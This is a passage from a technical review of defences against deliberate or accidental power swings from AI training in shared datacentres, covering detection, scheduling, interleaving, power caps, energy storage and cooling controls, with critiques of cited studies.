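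For a cloud provider, the biggest limitation is that an alarm means only that the work is undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the GPU ran non-AI computing tasks, which many cloud customers run legitimately. The check also can't tell a harmful training job from a harmless one if the customer has declared training. Alexakis and colleagues acknowledge that declared training could still conceal an adversary, but argue that the operator could at least restrict or reschedule it.

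### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an accurate check gives mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a provider checks 100,000 jobs, of which 10 are hostile. If the check catches all 10 but wrongly flags 0.6% of the honest jobs, or about 600, only 10 of the roughly 610 alarms, or 1.6%, are real. The 0.6% is Kimpson's figure for five-second windows of answer generation, and the rate for whole jobs in a busy cloud could be quite different.

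A second test can reduce false alarms. If it also catches all 10 hostile jobs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, about six of the 600 false alarms remain, so 10 of the roughly 16 jobs flagged by both tests are hostile. This assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Two tests based on the same power readings might wrongly flag the same honest jobs.

Continuous monitoring makes false alarms a bigger problem. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is easy to handle on a single GPU, but 10,000 GPUs with the same rate would produce about 1,100 an hour.

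An operator can avoid many of these alarms by monitoring the site's total power first and looking for the jobs responsible only when the total swings too much. An alarm about the total is useful even if the cause is innocent, because the operator has to reduce a dangerous swing either way. This approach would miss a job that slowly wears out one chip or corrupts its memory, since neither needs to change total power noticeably.

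### A flaw in the monitoring software

*High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, October 2026) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, a tool that publishes GPU readings for other software to collect. Anyone who could reach the vulnerable part of the tool over a network could crash the tool without logging in. Researchers at Lava, who reported the flaw to NVIDIA, found more than 2,000 servers with the tool open to the internet, and about a quarter of them also exposed the vulnerable part. Operators should therefore restrict access to the tool and treat a sudden loss of readings as a warning sign.

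## Tests of scheduler and account controls

An operator that has traced a power swing to a job can slow the job, change its timing or stop it. A scheduler that took power into account could act earlier, by choosing where each job runs and when it starts. According to Mughees and colleagues, current training systems already have controls that could do this, but mainly use them to improve speed and availability. The evidence for using them against harmful swings comes from simulations and one small hardware test.

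Scheduling can only help with slow power swings. In the hardware test, the servers changed power within about 100 milliseconds of one another. That timing is precise enough for a swing that repeats about once a second, but not for Bit2Watt's swings, which repeat in less than a millisecond. Ji and colleagues therefore call for defences that combine scheduling with power electronics. Scheduling also can't help a colocation operator, whose tenants run their own servers.

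### Power budgets and placement

A power budget for each tenant would have to limit swings as well as average use. A tenant that draws a steady 1 MW and one that alternates between 0.5 and 1.5 MW have the same average, but only the second strains the grid.

A tenant's GPU count gives a rough upper limit on how much the tenant can swing a site's power demand. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* estimates that one NVIDIA H100 can swing demand by up to 667 W, the difference between its full power of 700 W and its idle power of about 100 W, divided by 0.9 to allow for conversion losses. A tenant with 1,000 H100s could therefore cause a swing of about 0.67 MW, which is very small for a site of several hundred megawatts.

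The same tenant could have a much larger effect on a local breaker. At Meta's GB200 site, a panel supplies at most four racks of 36 GPUs, so a tenant with 144 GPUs could occupy a whole panel. Spreading those GPUs evenly over ten panels would cut the tenant's power swing at each panel to a tenth. This would protect the breakers, but it wouldn't protect the grid because the site's total swing would stay the same.

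Spreading a job out can also slow it down. GPUs in a training job exchange data constantly, so schedulers usually place them close together on the network. Ardestani and colleagues write that Meta's scheduler uses only the network layout, although the power supply branches differently from the network. They say that designing a scheduler that uses both layouts is an open research problem.

At Meta's site, more than half of the main switchboards had at least 160 kW to spare, while 13% had less than 50 kW. A scheduler could help somewhat by keeping the most variable jobs off the switchboards with the least spare capacity. But if this slowed data exchanges, the GPUs would spend longer at low power in every training step, and the customer would get less work done.

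A scheduler can also limit how fast a job's power rises when it starts. A job on 10,000 H100s could add about 6.7 MW. If the scheduler brought up the machines in ten groups, 30 seconds apart, each group would add about 0.67 MW. This would soften a planned start or stop, but not a crash or the power swings within each training step.

### Choosing when a job starts

Briefly delaying the start of jobs can keep them from running in step. Zhu, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing*, simulated a datacentre with an average demand of about 15 MW. They compared three ways of starting its jobs, none of which delayed a job by more than four seconds.

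| Start time | Average wait | Swing from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | 0.5 seconds | 4.7 MW |
| Random delay | 2.5 seconds | 3.5 MW |
| Delay chosen by software | 2.2 seconds | 3.2 MW |

For swings that repeated between once every five seconds and twice a second, random delays cut the mean square by 67% and optimised delays cut it by 74%. The typical size of the swings therefore fell by about 43% and 49%, so random delays gave most of the benefit. Unlike random delays, optimised delays need a forecast of each job's power, and Zhu and colleagues leave the effect of forecast errors to future work.

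Random start delays of a few seconds have little effect on a job that runs for hours. But they set only the initial timing, so they can't correct a job whose rhythm changes later. They also don't help with a single job that is large enough to disturb the grid by itself.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* proposes a check before a training job launches. The operator compares the job's GPU count with the largest number of GPUs that would keep the grid's frequency within a chosen limit. A formula calculates that maximum from the power swing of each GPU, the length of a training step and the properties of the grid's natural swings. On a model of the New England grid, the maximum at the worst step length was 66,900 GPUs if the natural swing had a damping ratio of 3%, and 222,900 if it was 10%. Changing the step length by less than a second made the frequency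 swing 7.4 times smaller.

The formula conservatively assumes that GPUs alternate between full power and idle. But the grid's damping depends on which generators are running, so the operator would need current data from the utility. The customer also controls the step length, for example by changing how much data the model processes per step. The check therefore works only if the customer describes the job truthfully and agrees to adjust it.

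A scheduler can also fill dips in power with other work. *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026) proposes running flexible inference tasks while training pauses to save a copy of the model. Some tasks would start just before the pause and finish in stages as training resumed. The scheduler would need to predict the pause well and have enough suitable inference work.

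Holding jobs in a queue seems less useful when an operator needs to cut total demand. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) examined a production cluster whose GPUs drew about 31 MW on average. Newly arrived jobs that had waited at least an hour offered an average reduction of only 0.008 MW, and none that the operator could depend on. This suggests that an operator facing an overload would have to slow jobs that are already running. The result is not evidence against delays of a few seconds, which change the timing of demand but not its total.

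### How interleaving works

Alexakis and colleagues propose retiming jobs while they run, so that one job's high-power phases line up with another's low-power phases. The scheduler sets the jobs to the same rate and then adjusts their timing.

Suppose job A draws 2 MW for half a second while it calculates, then 1 MW for half a second while it exchanges data. Job B is the same except that its exchange takes 0.3 seconds. A repeats every second and B every 0.8 seconds, so they drift in and out of step every four seconds.

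The scheduler matches the two jobs' rates by adding 0.2 seconds to each of B's low-power phases. It can't speed A up, because the calculation and the exchange can't be shortened. Both jobs now repeat once a second, so their relative timing stays fixed.

If the jobs happen to be in step, the scheduler then delays B once, by half a second.

| | First half of each second | Second half of each second |
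|---|---|---|
| Job A | 2 MW | 1 MW |
| Job B, in step | 2 MW | 1 MW |
| Total, in step | 4 MW | 2 MW |
| Job B, after the delay | 1 MW | 2 MW |
| Total, after the delay | 3 MW | 3 MW |

The total no longer swings, but B completes only four training steps in the time it used to complete five.

Many jobs calculate for more than half of each step, so the power swings of two such jobs can't cancel completely. Five equal jobs that each spend a fifth of the step at low power can cancel completely if they take turns, so that exactly one is at low power at any moment. Cancelling a 40 MW swing takes 40 MW of opposing swings, so interleaving does little at a site where one job uses most of the power.

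For a larger mix, the method of Alexakis and colleagues adjusts one job at a time, giving it the delay that most reduces the total swing. It cycles through the jobs until the improvement is negligible, then repeats the process with the jobs in other orders, because the order can affect the result. This took 1.2 seconds for 100 jobs.

### Tests of interleaving

Alexakis and colleagues tested the method in four settings. The demand figures are root-mean-square (RMS) values, which measure the typical distance from the average.

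| Test | Type | Result | Effect on job speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 jobs in step | Simulation | Demand swing fell from 30.7 to 4.6 MW | One delay per job |
| Three large jobs at different rates, plus background jobs | Simulation | Demand swing fell from 26.6 to 17.3 MW | Two large jobs ran 25% and 36% slower |
| 20 servers, scaled to 1 GW | Hardware-in-the-loop | Demand swing fell from 199 to 31 MW | One delay per job |
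| Two facilities with one job each | Simulation | Voltage swings fell by 47–76% at 47 grid locations | One job ran 6% slower |

In the hardware-in-the-loop test, 20 servers with ordinary processors, drawing at most about 9 kW, represented a 1 GW site on a simulated Saudi grid. Once the servers had synchronized, the method retimed them and cut the demand swing by 84%. The frequency swing at one generator fell by 70%, from 0.067 to 0.020 Hz.

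This is good evidence that retiming can work on real servers quickly enough to stop a swing from building up. But the servers already had the same rate, so the test covered only the delays, not the slowing of faster jobs.

Each server stood for 50 MW, or about 28,000 GPUs at the density of Meta's site, so the result assumes that 28,000 GPUs would respond to a timing command as one machine. The test did not show whether training software would tolerate the delays, or how long the commands would take to reach a large site. The simulated adversary's servers also belonged to the researchers and obeyed every command, which a real adversary's servers might not do.

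The two-facility simulation gives a better estimate of the throughput lost when the jobs' rates differ. The facilities' combined power demand rose and fell every 20 seconds as their jobs drifted in and out of step. Slowing one job by 6% matched the rates and kept 96.8% of the total throughput, weighted by power. The method then chose the timing that best cancelled the effects at the 47 locations. In practice, the two operators would have to cooperate and share an accurate model of the grid.

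The two jobs lost little speed because their rates were already similar. The case with three large jobs is closer to a shared facility. In that case, two customers lost a quarter or more of their speed, and the site's RMS swing fell by only 35%, although the swing in the frequency band that most concerned the researchers fell by 88%.

Real training steps also vary in length, which makes jobs drift apart again. When Alexakis and colleagues recalculated the delays every eight cycles, the method kept its full effect with variations of up to 3%. With variations of 10%, the signal energy fell by 40–50%, so the swing shrank by only about 23–29%.

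### Power caps as a defence

A power cap can prevent an overload, but it matters whose jobs it slows. Ardestani and colleagues tested Meta's power-capping software by lowering one power device's limit by 22% and starting a heavy, high-priority job on some of the servers it supplied. The software cut the power limits of GPUs running low-priority jobs to the minimum, and the average power of those GPUs' servers fell by about 7%. The caps stayed in place for six minutes after the one-minute heavy job ended.

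The software slows small jobs before large ones, because slowing a single GPU can hold back a whole training job. This makes sense in a cluster that one company uses for its own work. But in a shared facility, a large tenant could cause an overload and the software could slow smaller tenants instead. A fairer rule would first slow the tenants that had exceeded their power budgets.

Caps can also change the timing of jobs. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (Le Roux Tardif, 2026) uses theory and simulation to examine whether a shared cap could synchronize independent jobs. The result depends mainly on how quickly the cap responds.

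Suppose job A starts each calculation slightly before job B. While both are calculating, their total power exceeds the cap, and the controller slows them equally. If the controller responds after a short delay, the slowdown continues briefly after A has finished calculating. A is then exchanging data, so a slower processor hardly affects it, but B is still calculating and falls further behind A.

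If the delay is longer than half a training step, the slowdown is still active when the next calculation begins. Job A starts calculating first, so the slowdown affects it while job B is still exchanging data. Job B then catches up, and the jobs synchronize.

For the training steps of two to six seconds that Le Roux Tardif considers, a cap's response delay becomes dangerous at about one to three seconds. Caps that respond within milliseconds have delays far below that. In the simulations, the jobs' timing scored an average of 0.03 with shorter delays and 0.86 with longer ones, on a scale from 0 (evenly scattered) to 1 (all in step). With 800 jobs in step, the total swing was about 25 times as large as with independent jobs. With shorter delays, it was 16–35% smaller than with independent jobs.

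Alexakis and colleagues correctly cite this preprint for its prediction that power caps can synchronise jobs, but they omit its more reassuring result that fast caps push jobs out of sync.

Meta's caps probably have little effect on timing in either direction. Their slow response is a concern, but averaging over seven seconds removes roughly four fifths or more of a swing that repeats every two to six seconds. The caps also stay in place for minutes, so they can't follow individual training steps.

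The simulations showed two exceptions to the protection that short delays gave. Very strong capping could bring jobs into step even when the delay was short. Nearly identical jobs could also form three evenly spaced groups, which made the site's power swing three times in each training step. An operator watching only for one swing per step would miss these faster swings.

Le Roux Tardif therefore recommends giving jobs different rates, although this slows them somewhat. That recommendation conflicts with interleaving, which gives jobs a common rate. Interleaved jobs no longer drift apart by themselves, so a timing error would persist until the scheduler corrected it. An operator that used both interleaving and power caps would need to test them together.

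The preprint uses no datacentre measurements, and its main model assumes the cap is active much of the time. Le Roux Tardif proposes running two jobs under one fast cap to see whether they move apart. Repeating this with a slower controller would test whether the effect reverses.

### Slowing or stopping a suspect job

*Memory DoS Attacks in Multi-tenant Clouds* (2016) describes attackers who used virtual machines to overload memory shared with other customers. The defence slowed selected virtual machines to identify the source and limit the harm. An operator could look for the source of a power swing in a similar way, by briefly delaying a suspect job and checking whether the swing in the site's total power use changed.

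Such a test would not show whether the job's owner intended harm, because training that swings sharply between high and low power may just be inefficient. If the operator slowed every such job, it would penalize customers with less skill or older software for a problem they did not know they were causing.

Interleaving can also penalise efficient customers, because the faster jobs have to wait. Suppose one job repeats once a second and another 1.9 times a second. Matching their rates would mean slowing the second job by 47%. Slowing the first by only 5% would also keep their relative timing fixed, because the second would then run at exactly twice its rate. But jobs running at different rates can at best partly fill each other's low-power phases. The operator would have to decide how much smoothing is worth the lost work, and whether to compensate the customers it slows.

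A customer who rents whole machines may control the software that would carry out these changes. The provider could then ask the customer to install a timing tool, or enforce limits through hardware that the customer can't change. As a last resort, it could shut the machines down. Stopping a very large job all at once would cause a sudden drop in power demand, so the provider should stop it in stages unless equipment is in immediate danger.

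### Quotas, identity checks and contracts

Before any job starts, account controls can limit how much harm a tenant could do. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure publish quotas on how much computing each customer can use in a region, though customers can request increases. The quotas are generally set in processor cores or GPUs, not in watts or the size of a power swing. The three companies' terms also forbid customers from disrupting their services.

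A quota limits a tenant's maximum swing, but it works as a security measure only if the provider knows which accounts belong to the same customer. The adversary that Alexakis and colleagues describe uses false identities to keep the provider from linking its accounts. Stronger identity checks would make large numbers of accounts harder to obtain. A provider could also raise quotas gradually as a customer builds a record of payment and ordinary use. Alexakis and colleagues tested none of these controls, so their study can't show how many false accounts a provider would catch or how many honest customers it would delay.

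If customers declared training jobs in advance, as Alexakis and colleagues propose, the scheduler would also get information it needs, such as the number of GPUs and the expected length of a training step. They suggest that if a job still caused large power swings, the operator could charge its owner or cut it off. However, customers may not know a new job's power pattern before they run it, and the pattern can change when they change their code. A short trial run could give the scheduler a measured pattern.

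Contracts could limit power swings directly, much as colocation contracts limit normal power use. They could specify how the provider will measure a swing, how long the customer has to correct it, and when the provider may retime or slow the job. These terms would give honest customers fair warning and a reason to make their training more efficient. A financial penalty would do little to deter someone using a false identity, so the provider would still need automatic technical limits.

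## Tests of power smoothing, storage and cooling controls

Some technical limits act directly on the power a rack draws or the coolant it receives, so they work even if the provider does not know who a tenant is or what it intends. Engineers designed most of them for ordinary AI training, and few have been tested against workloads meant to cause harm.

| Equipment or method | Type of test | Workload |
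|---|---|---|
| Extra computation that fills power dips | Real GPUs, including a very large cluster | Ordinary training |
| Smoothing built into the GPU | Real GPUs and simulation | Artificial square wave; recorded training |
| Capacitors in the rack's power supplies | Real rack | Ordinary training |
| Rack battery and filter | 10 kW prototype | Ordinary training |
| Existing server power supplies and UPS | 8 kW testbed | Bit2Watt attack |
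| Existing storage at a supercomputer | Working facility | Imitation of an attack |
| Cooling that the scheduler warns in advance | Simulation | Ordinary jobs, some with wrong labels |

The two tests with disruptive workloads measured equipment that was already in place. They did not test an added defence.

### Filling the dips with extra computation

Choukse and colleagues built software called Firefly, which runs matrix multiplications whenever a GPU's training work pauses, only to keep the GPU's power use from dropping. Firefly could hold a GPU at up to its full rated power, and it slowed training by less than 5%.

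Firefly needs to detect a dip almost immediately to fill it with extra work. A swing that repeats 20 times a second would need new filler work every 50 milliseconds, but the GPU provides reliable readings only every 100 milliseconds. Firefly therefore used faster activity counters, but processing them every millisecond took up many of the server's CPU cores. The filler also shared software with the training job, so a fault in one could crash the other. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar method with its own millisecond-scale activity signal.

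Meta chose a simpler design because its power readings were too slow to start and stop the filler in time. In the design Ardestani and colleagues describe, the filler runs all the time and measures how long its own instructions take. If they slow down, the training job needs that part of the GPU, so the filler stops using it. The filler can draw nearly 800 W per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. It removed the power swings caused by training on a cluster the size of a whole datacentre region, which is the strongest evidence that smoothing works at full scale.

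Meta runs its own jobs and can switch the filler on with a single software setting. Cloud customers usually have direct control of the GPUs they rent, so a provider would need their cooperation to run the filler, which a hostile tenant would not give.

Filler also uses power and produces heat. On an oversubscribed feed, it can bring an overload closer while it makes the power steadier.

### Smoothing built into the GPU

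NVIDIA's GB200 can smooth its power draw without relying on the training software. The operator sets how fast power may rise and fall, a minimum power level, and how long the GPU stays at that level after work stops. The GPU's power controller enforces these settings and burns extra power when necessary.

Choukse and colleagues tested power smoothing on real GB200s by running a program that switched between high and low power, with the minimum set to 65% of the GPU's rated power. The program's load resembled the simplest kind of power attack, but the test was meant to show that the feature worked. They then simulated a 90% minimum on a recording of real training, which raised energy use by 10.5%. For a 100 MW job, that is 10.5 MW of extra power, or about $9 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

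Even at the highest setting, the minimum power can't exceed 90% of rated power, and the limit on short peaks can't go below 110%. A 100 MW job could therefore still swing by 20 MW, which would exceed a utility's 10 MW limit.

Both the customer's software and the provider's management system can set these limits. To protect against a hostile customer, the provider would have to set them itself and prevent the customer from changing them.

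The smoothing hardware also wears out. Choukse and colleagues say the GB200 has a built-in counter to track this wear, which depends on how often the hardware smooths power and how much extra energy it burns. They expect the hardware to last a reasonable time compared with a GPU's usual five years, but they had no long-term data. A provider could compare the counter before and after each lease to see whether one customer had used up an unusual share of the hardware's life.

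### What newer racks include

Storage can smooth power without burning energy by charging when the GPUs draw little power and discharging when they draw a lot. According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, the GB300 rack's power supplies contain capacitors that store 65 joules per GPU. The rack also limits power when a job starts and burns power briefly when a job stops, so that demand changes gradually.

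NVIDIA tested the new power supplies in a GB200 rack that was training a language model. The rack's peak demand from the grid was 30% lower than with the old power supplies. Santiago Grijalva of Georgia Tech told Utility Dive that the technology was "a moderate big deal" but limited to NVIDIA's high-end systems.

The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack stores about six times as much, 400 joules per GPU. Its GPUs monitor how full the capacitors are and adjust their power accordingly, the kind of coordination Choukse and colleagues had recommended. NVIDIA says this lowers peak current by up to 25% and removes the need for "massive battery packs". That may be true for short swings, but a calculation of the energy involved shows that it isn't true for long ones.

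### How large a buffer has to be

Suppose a site's power switches between 100 MW and 200 MW once a second, spending half a second at each level. To hold the grid's supply at the 150 MW average, storage has to provide 50 MW for half a second and then absorb 50 MW for half a second. The energy is

50 MW × 0.5 s = 25 MJ, or about 7 kWh

Each discharge is about 7 kWh, which is about as much as a small home battery holds. But the storage must deliver it at 50 MW, 86,400 times a day, for a daily total of 600 MWh.

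If the swing comes from 100,000 GPUs that each vary by 1,000 W, each GPU needs 250 joules of storage. The GB300's 65 joules would cover about a quarter of this. Vera Rubin's 400 joules would be enough if at least 250 joules were usable. Some of the stored energy can't be used because a capacitor's voltage can't fall to zero while it supplies a rack.

Power is much harder to smooth during a pause to save a copy of the model. If each GPU's power falls 500 W below average for 20 seconds, its storage has to absorb 10,000 joules, or 25 times Vera Rubin's capacity. The site would need batteries or filler computation for such pauses.

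### Capacitors, batteries and flywheels

| Storage | Main limit | Wear from constant use | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitors | Little energy for their size | Low, if they stay cool | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Batteries | Power and total energy moved | Can be high | Seconds to hours |
| Flywheels | Power of the motor and electronics | Mechanical rather than chemical | Seconds to minutes |

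Supercapacitors, which store much more energy than ordinary capacitors, tolerate very frequent charging with little wear, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026). But at one full cycle a second, a device rated for a million cycles would reach that number in about 12 days. Designers can extend its life by installing more capacity and using only a small part of it in each cycle.

Batteries hold far more energy, so their size depends on power and wear. A battery that can safely discharge in 25 minutes would need to hold about 21 MWh to supply 50 MW. Each swing would use 0.03% of that, but a day's swings would add up to 29 full discharges. With the same rated life as in the earlier battery example, it would last about six months, or longer if shallow cycles wear it less.

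The batteries in an ordinary UPS are poorly suited to smoothing the power demand of AI training. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) points out that they hold only minutes of supply and that their makers don't intend them for constant smoothing. Using them this way could also wear them out before they are needed in a mains failure.

A flywheel stores energy in a spinning rotor. A set of flywheels that can supply 50 MW for 15 seconds holds 750 MJ, and taking out 25 MJ slows the rotors by less than 2%. The rotors don't suffer chemical wear, but the bearings and electronics work continuously. The supercomputer test by Alexakis and colleagues doesn't show how well flywheels smooth power swings, because the machine reportedly had batteries too and the researchers did not test it with the storage switched off.

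Storage protects different equipment depending on its location. A large battery where the site joins the grid protects the grid, but power swings still pass through the shared UPSs, distribution units and cables inside the site. The same is true of grid-side equipment, such as the storage system that Siemens Energy's *Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant* (2025) proposes to protect nearby generators. Storage in the rack stops the swings before they reach this shared equipment, but Mughees and colleagues warn that it also adds new ways for the rack to fail, and that its protection has to work with the rack's other protection.

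### A rack battery that limits any workload

*EasyRider*, from a team at Stanford University, tests a rack-level system on a 10 kW prototype. A passive filter made of coils and capacitors removes fast changes in power, and a battery handles slow ones.

The filter stores little energy, so it has no effect on a swing that repeats once a second. When a swing repeats 1,000 times a second, which is in Bit2Watt's range, the filter reduces it by a factor of about 1,000. A filter like this can amplify swings near its natural frequency, so the prototype includes an extra branch that damps them.

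Sensors and electronics control the battery directly, without waiting for software. They make the power drawn from the supply change at

0.1 × (rack power − supply power) per second

In the 100 MW example, the gap between rack power and supply power is about 50 MW, so the supply changes by about 5 MW a second. Because the gap reverses after half a second, the 100 MW swing shrinks to about 2.5 MW.

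The battery provides the difference between rack power and supply power, so under this formula the net energy it gives up is always ten seconds times the change in supply power. For a 10 kW rack, that is at most 100 kJ, or 28 watt-hours. No pattern of computing within the rack's power rating can drain the battery further, except through losses.

In tests, the system kept both a published recording of large-scale training and a small training job on two old GPUs within its limits. In the small job, it used 19% less energy than filler computation. The experiments did not include a hostile workload, but the guarantee applies whether or not power swings are deliberate, so the system is a more convincing defence against deliberate swings than its modest tests suggest.

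The main gap in the guarantee is that losses slowly change the battery's charge, so a separate program has to correct it. The paper says this correction takes only milliamps, but in its test the charge fell from about 62% to 50% in 20 minutes. For a 74 amp-hour battery, that requires an average of nearly 27 amps. A hostile test should therefore check whether constant large swings can push the charge out of range faster than the program corrects it.

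Power swings also wear out the battery. An ageing model predicted that it would last about 60 years on a recording of ordinary training and about ten years on one with deeper, more frequent swings. In the second case, the battery charged or discharged at an average rate that would empty it in about four hours. Swings of the full 10 kW all day would make that rate nearly five times as high, and the battery would last about two years if wear is proportional to the energy moved.

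The parts cost about $3,500, or $0.35 per watt, compared with $10–25 per watt for the rest of a datacentre's power infrastructure. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype with the same rating and cost, and stresses that it needs no changes to the customer's software. A provider might therefore find it cheaper to put such a system in every rack than to identify every tenant that needs one.

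Utilities could encourage power smoothing by using their connection rules to limit swings in a site's power use. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes guidance that points to limits on how much a site's power may vary at each frequency. Such limits would apply whatever caused the swing.

### UPS and breaker settings

Making a UPS respond more gradually would smooth slow power swings only if its internal capacitors could cover the difference between the power it draws and the power it delivers. In the 100 MW example, they would need to supply 25 MJ, the same as any other buffer, and a normal UPS stores far less than that outside its batteries.

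Fast power swings pushed the UPS into current limiting in the Bit2Watt testbed. Storage or filters between the GPUs and the UPS could prevent this, but storage on the grid side would act too late to protect the UPS. Ji and colleagues recommend batteries, supercapacitors and filters, but they did not test them against their attack.

Protection settings involve a more difficult compromise between protecting equipment and avoiding outages. With the relay formula given earlier, a current 20% above the threshold trips the breaker after about 8 seconds if k is 0.2, and after about 38 seconds if k is 1. The faster setting exposes the cables to only a fifth as much overload heating. But it also means that a ten-second surge of this size, whether accidental or deliberate, would cut off every customer on the circuit even though it would not harm the cables.

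Operators can keep an overload on one tenant's circuit from affecting other tenants by making the breaker nearest that tenant trip before the shared one. This doesn't help when every tenant stays within its own limit but their combined draw exceeds the shared limit. In that case, power caps have to act before the shared breaker trips.

Meta's caps appear fast enough to start reducing power well before a 20% overload would trip a main switchboard. Ardestani and colleagues report that power readings usually take about a second to arrive, occasionally up to 4.5 seconds, and that servers apply new limits in less than a second. With the seven-second average added to these delays, the first reduction should come within about 13 seconds.

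Caps also need to fail safely. If a Meta server stops receiving regular signals from the cap controller, it returns to a lower, safe power limit. Without this fallback, an attack or fault that disabled the controller could leave the breakers as the only protection.

Choukse and colleagues propose another backstop, which would monitor the whole site for dangerous oscillations in power use. It would slow jobs first and disconnect circuits only if that failed. The order matters because sudden disconnections have already disturbed the grid.

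### Cooling that knows which jobs are coming

Power controls also limit heat, but cooling can still fall behind when a rack's load rises suddenly. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (Sunkara, 2026) describes how ordinary controllers wait for a sensor to show a rise in temperature, then calculate a new valve position and move the valve. This takes about 30 to 50 seconds, while an inference job can reach full power in two or three seconds.

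The 200 kW rack in the earlier example has a coolant loop that holds 100 kg of water. If the rack has been drawing 50 kW and the coolant flow is set for that load, a jump to full power leaves up to 150 kW of excess heat in the loop. At that rate, the water would warm by about 14 °C in 40 seconds. The real rise would be smaller, because hotter water carries away more heat even at the same flow.

Sunkara's method uses information the scheduler already has. Between 20 and 60 seconds before a job starts, the scheduler sends the cooling controller the job's type, GPU count and start time. The controller then opens the valves in advance and uses temperature readings for smaller corrections.

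Sunkara tested this in simulation on six racks that shared one coolant distribution unit. Each of 120 trials ran the same jobs with an ordinary controller and with the new one.

| Controller | Time racks spent above 78 °C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% |
| New, with advance notice | 19.5% |
| New, without advance notice | 25.5% |

The new controller cut the time above the limit by 56.4% but increased pumping effort by 25.4%. About three quarters of the improvement remained without advance notice, which casts doubt on Sunkara's conclusion that advance notice is the key to it. The new controller may have done better largely because it pumped more coolant. In one trial, it kept the racks at 48.5 °C on average, compared with 66.4 °C for the ordinary controller. A fairer comparison would give both controllers the same pumping effort.

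The simulated racks were also unrealistic. One reached 159 °C under the ordinary controller, but real chips would have slowed down or shut off well before that. The likely cause is that the model gives each rack the thermal mass of a single eight-GPU server but lets it run many more GPUs. In a ten-minute trial with 298 jobs, the training jobs alone would put about 80 GPUs on each rack, and the temperature would rise far too quickly. With eight GPUs at 400 W each, the paper's equation gives a steady temperature of about 50 °C, even at the lowest coolant flow.

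The idea is still sensible, since a controller with advance notice of a change in heat can prepare for it. But the simulation doesn't show how much this would help in a real datacentre.

### If a tenant misstates its job

Sunkara tested the effect of honest mistakes by randomly swapping 20% of the "training" and "inference" labels. Total rack overheating, which counts both temperature and duration, rose by 29%. The share of time above the limit stayed low because temperature readings let the controller correct part of the error.

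With the published settings, a false label changes the coolant flow very little. The controller allows 400 W for each training GPU and 375 W for each inference GPU. The inference figure is 250 W multiplied by 1.5, because delays in inference matter more to users. A training job labelled as inference would therefore get about 6% less coolant in advance.

Deliberate misstatement could do more harm than random errors, because random errors partly cancel out across racks, while a tenant could make the same false statement about all its jobs. The risk would be greater if the provider set coolant flow from a tenant's own estimate of its heat than if it used only broad job types. A job whose heat was understated would start with too little coolant, and one whose heat was overstated could take coolant from its neighbours, because the controller reduces every rack's flow in proportion when the shared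 pump reaches its limit.

The provider can get most of this information without relying on the tenant. It knows how many GPUs it has rented out, and it can measure how much power they draw. A cautiously designed controller would start with enough flow for a new tenant's GPUs to run at full power, then adjust it once measurements were available. It would also guarantee each rack a minimum flow that no other tenant's declaration could reduce. This would use more pumping energy, but a tenant's false declaration could then do little more than slow that tenant's own chips.
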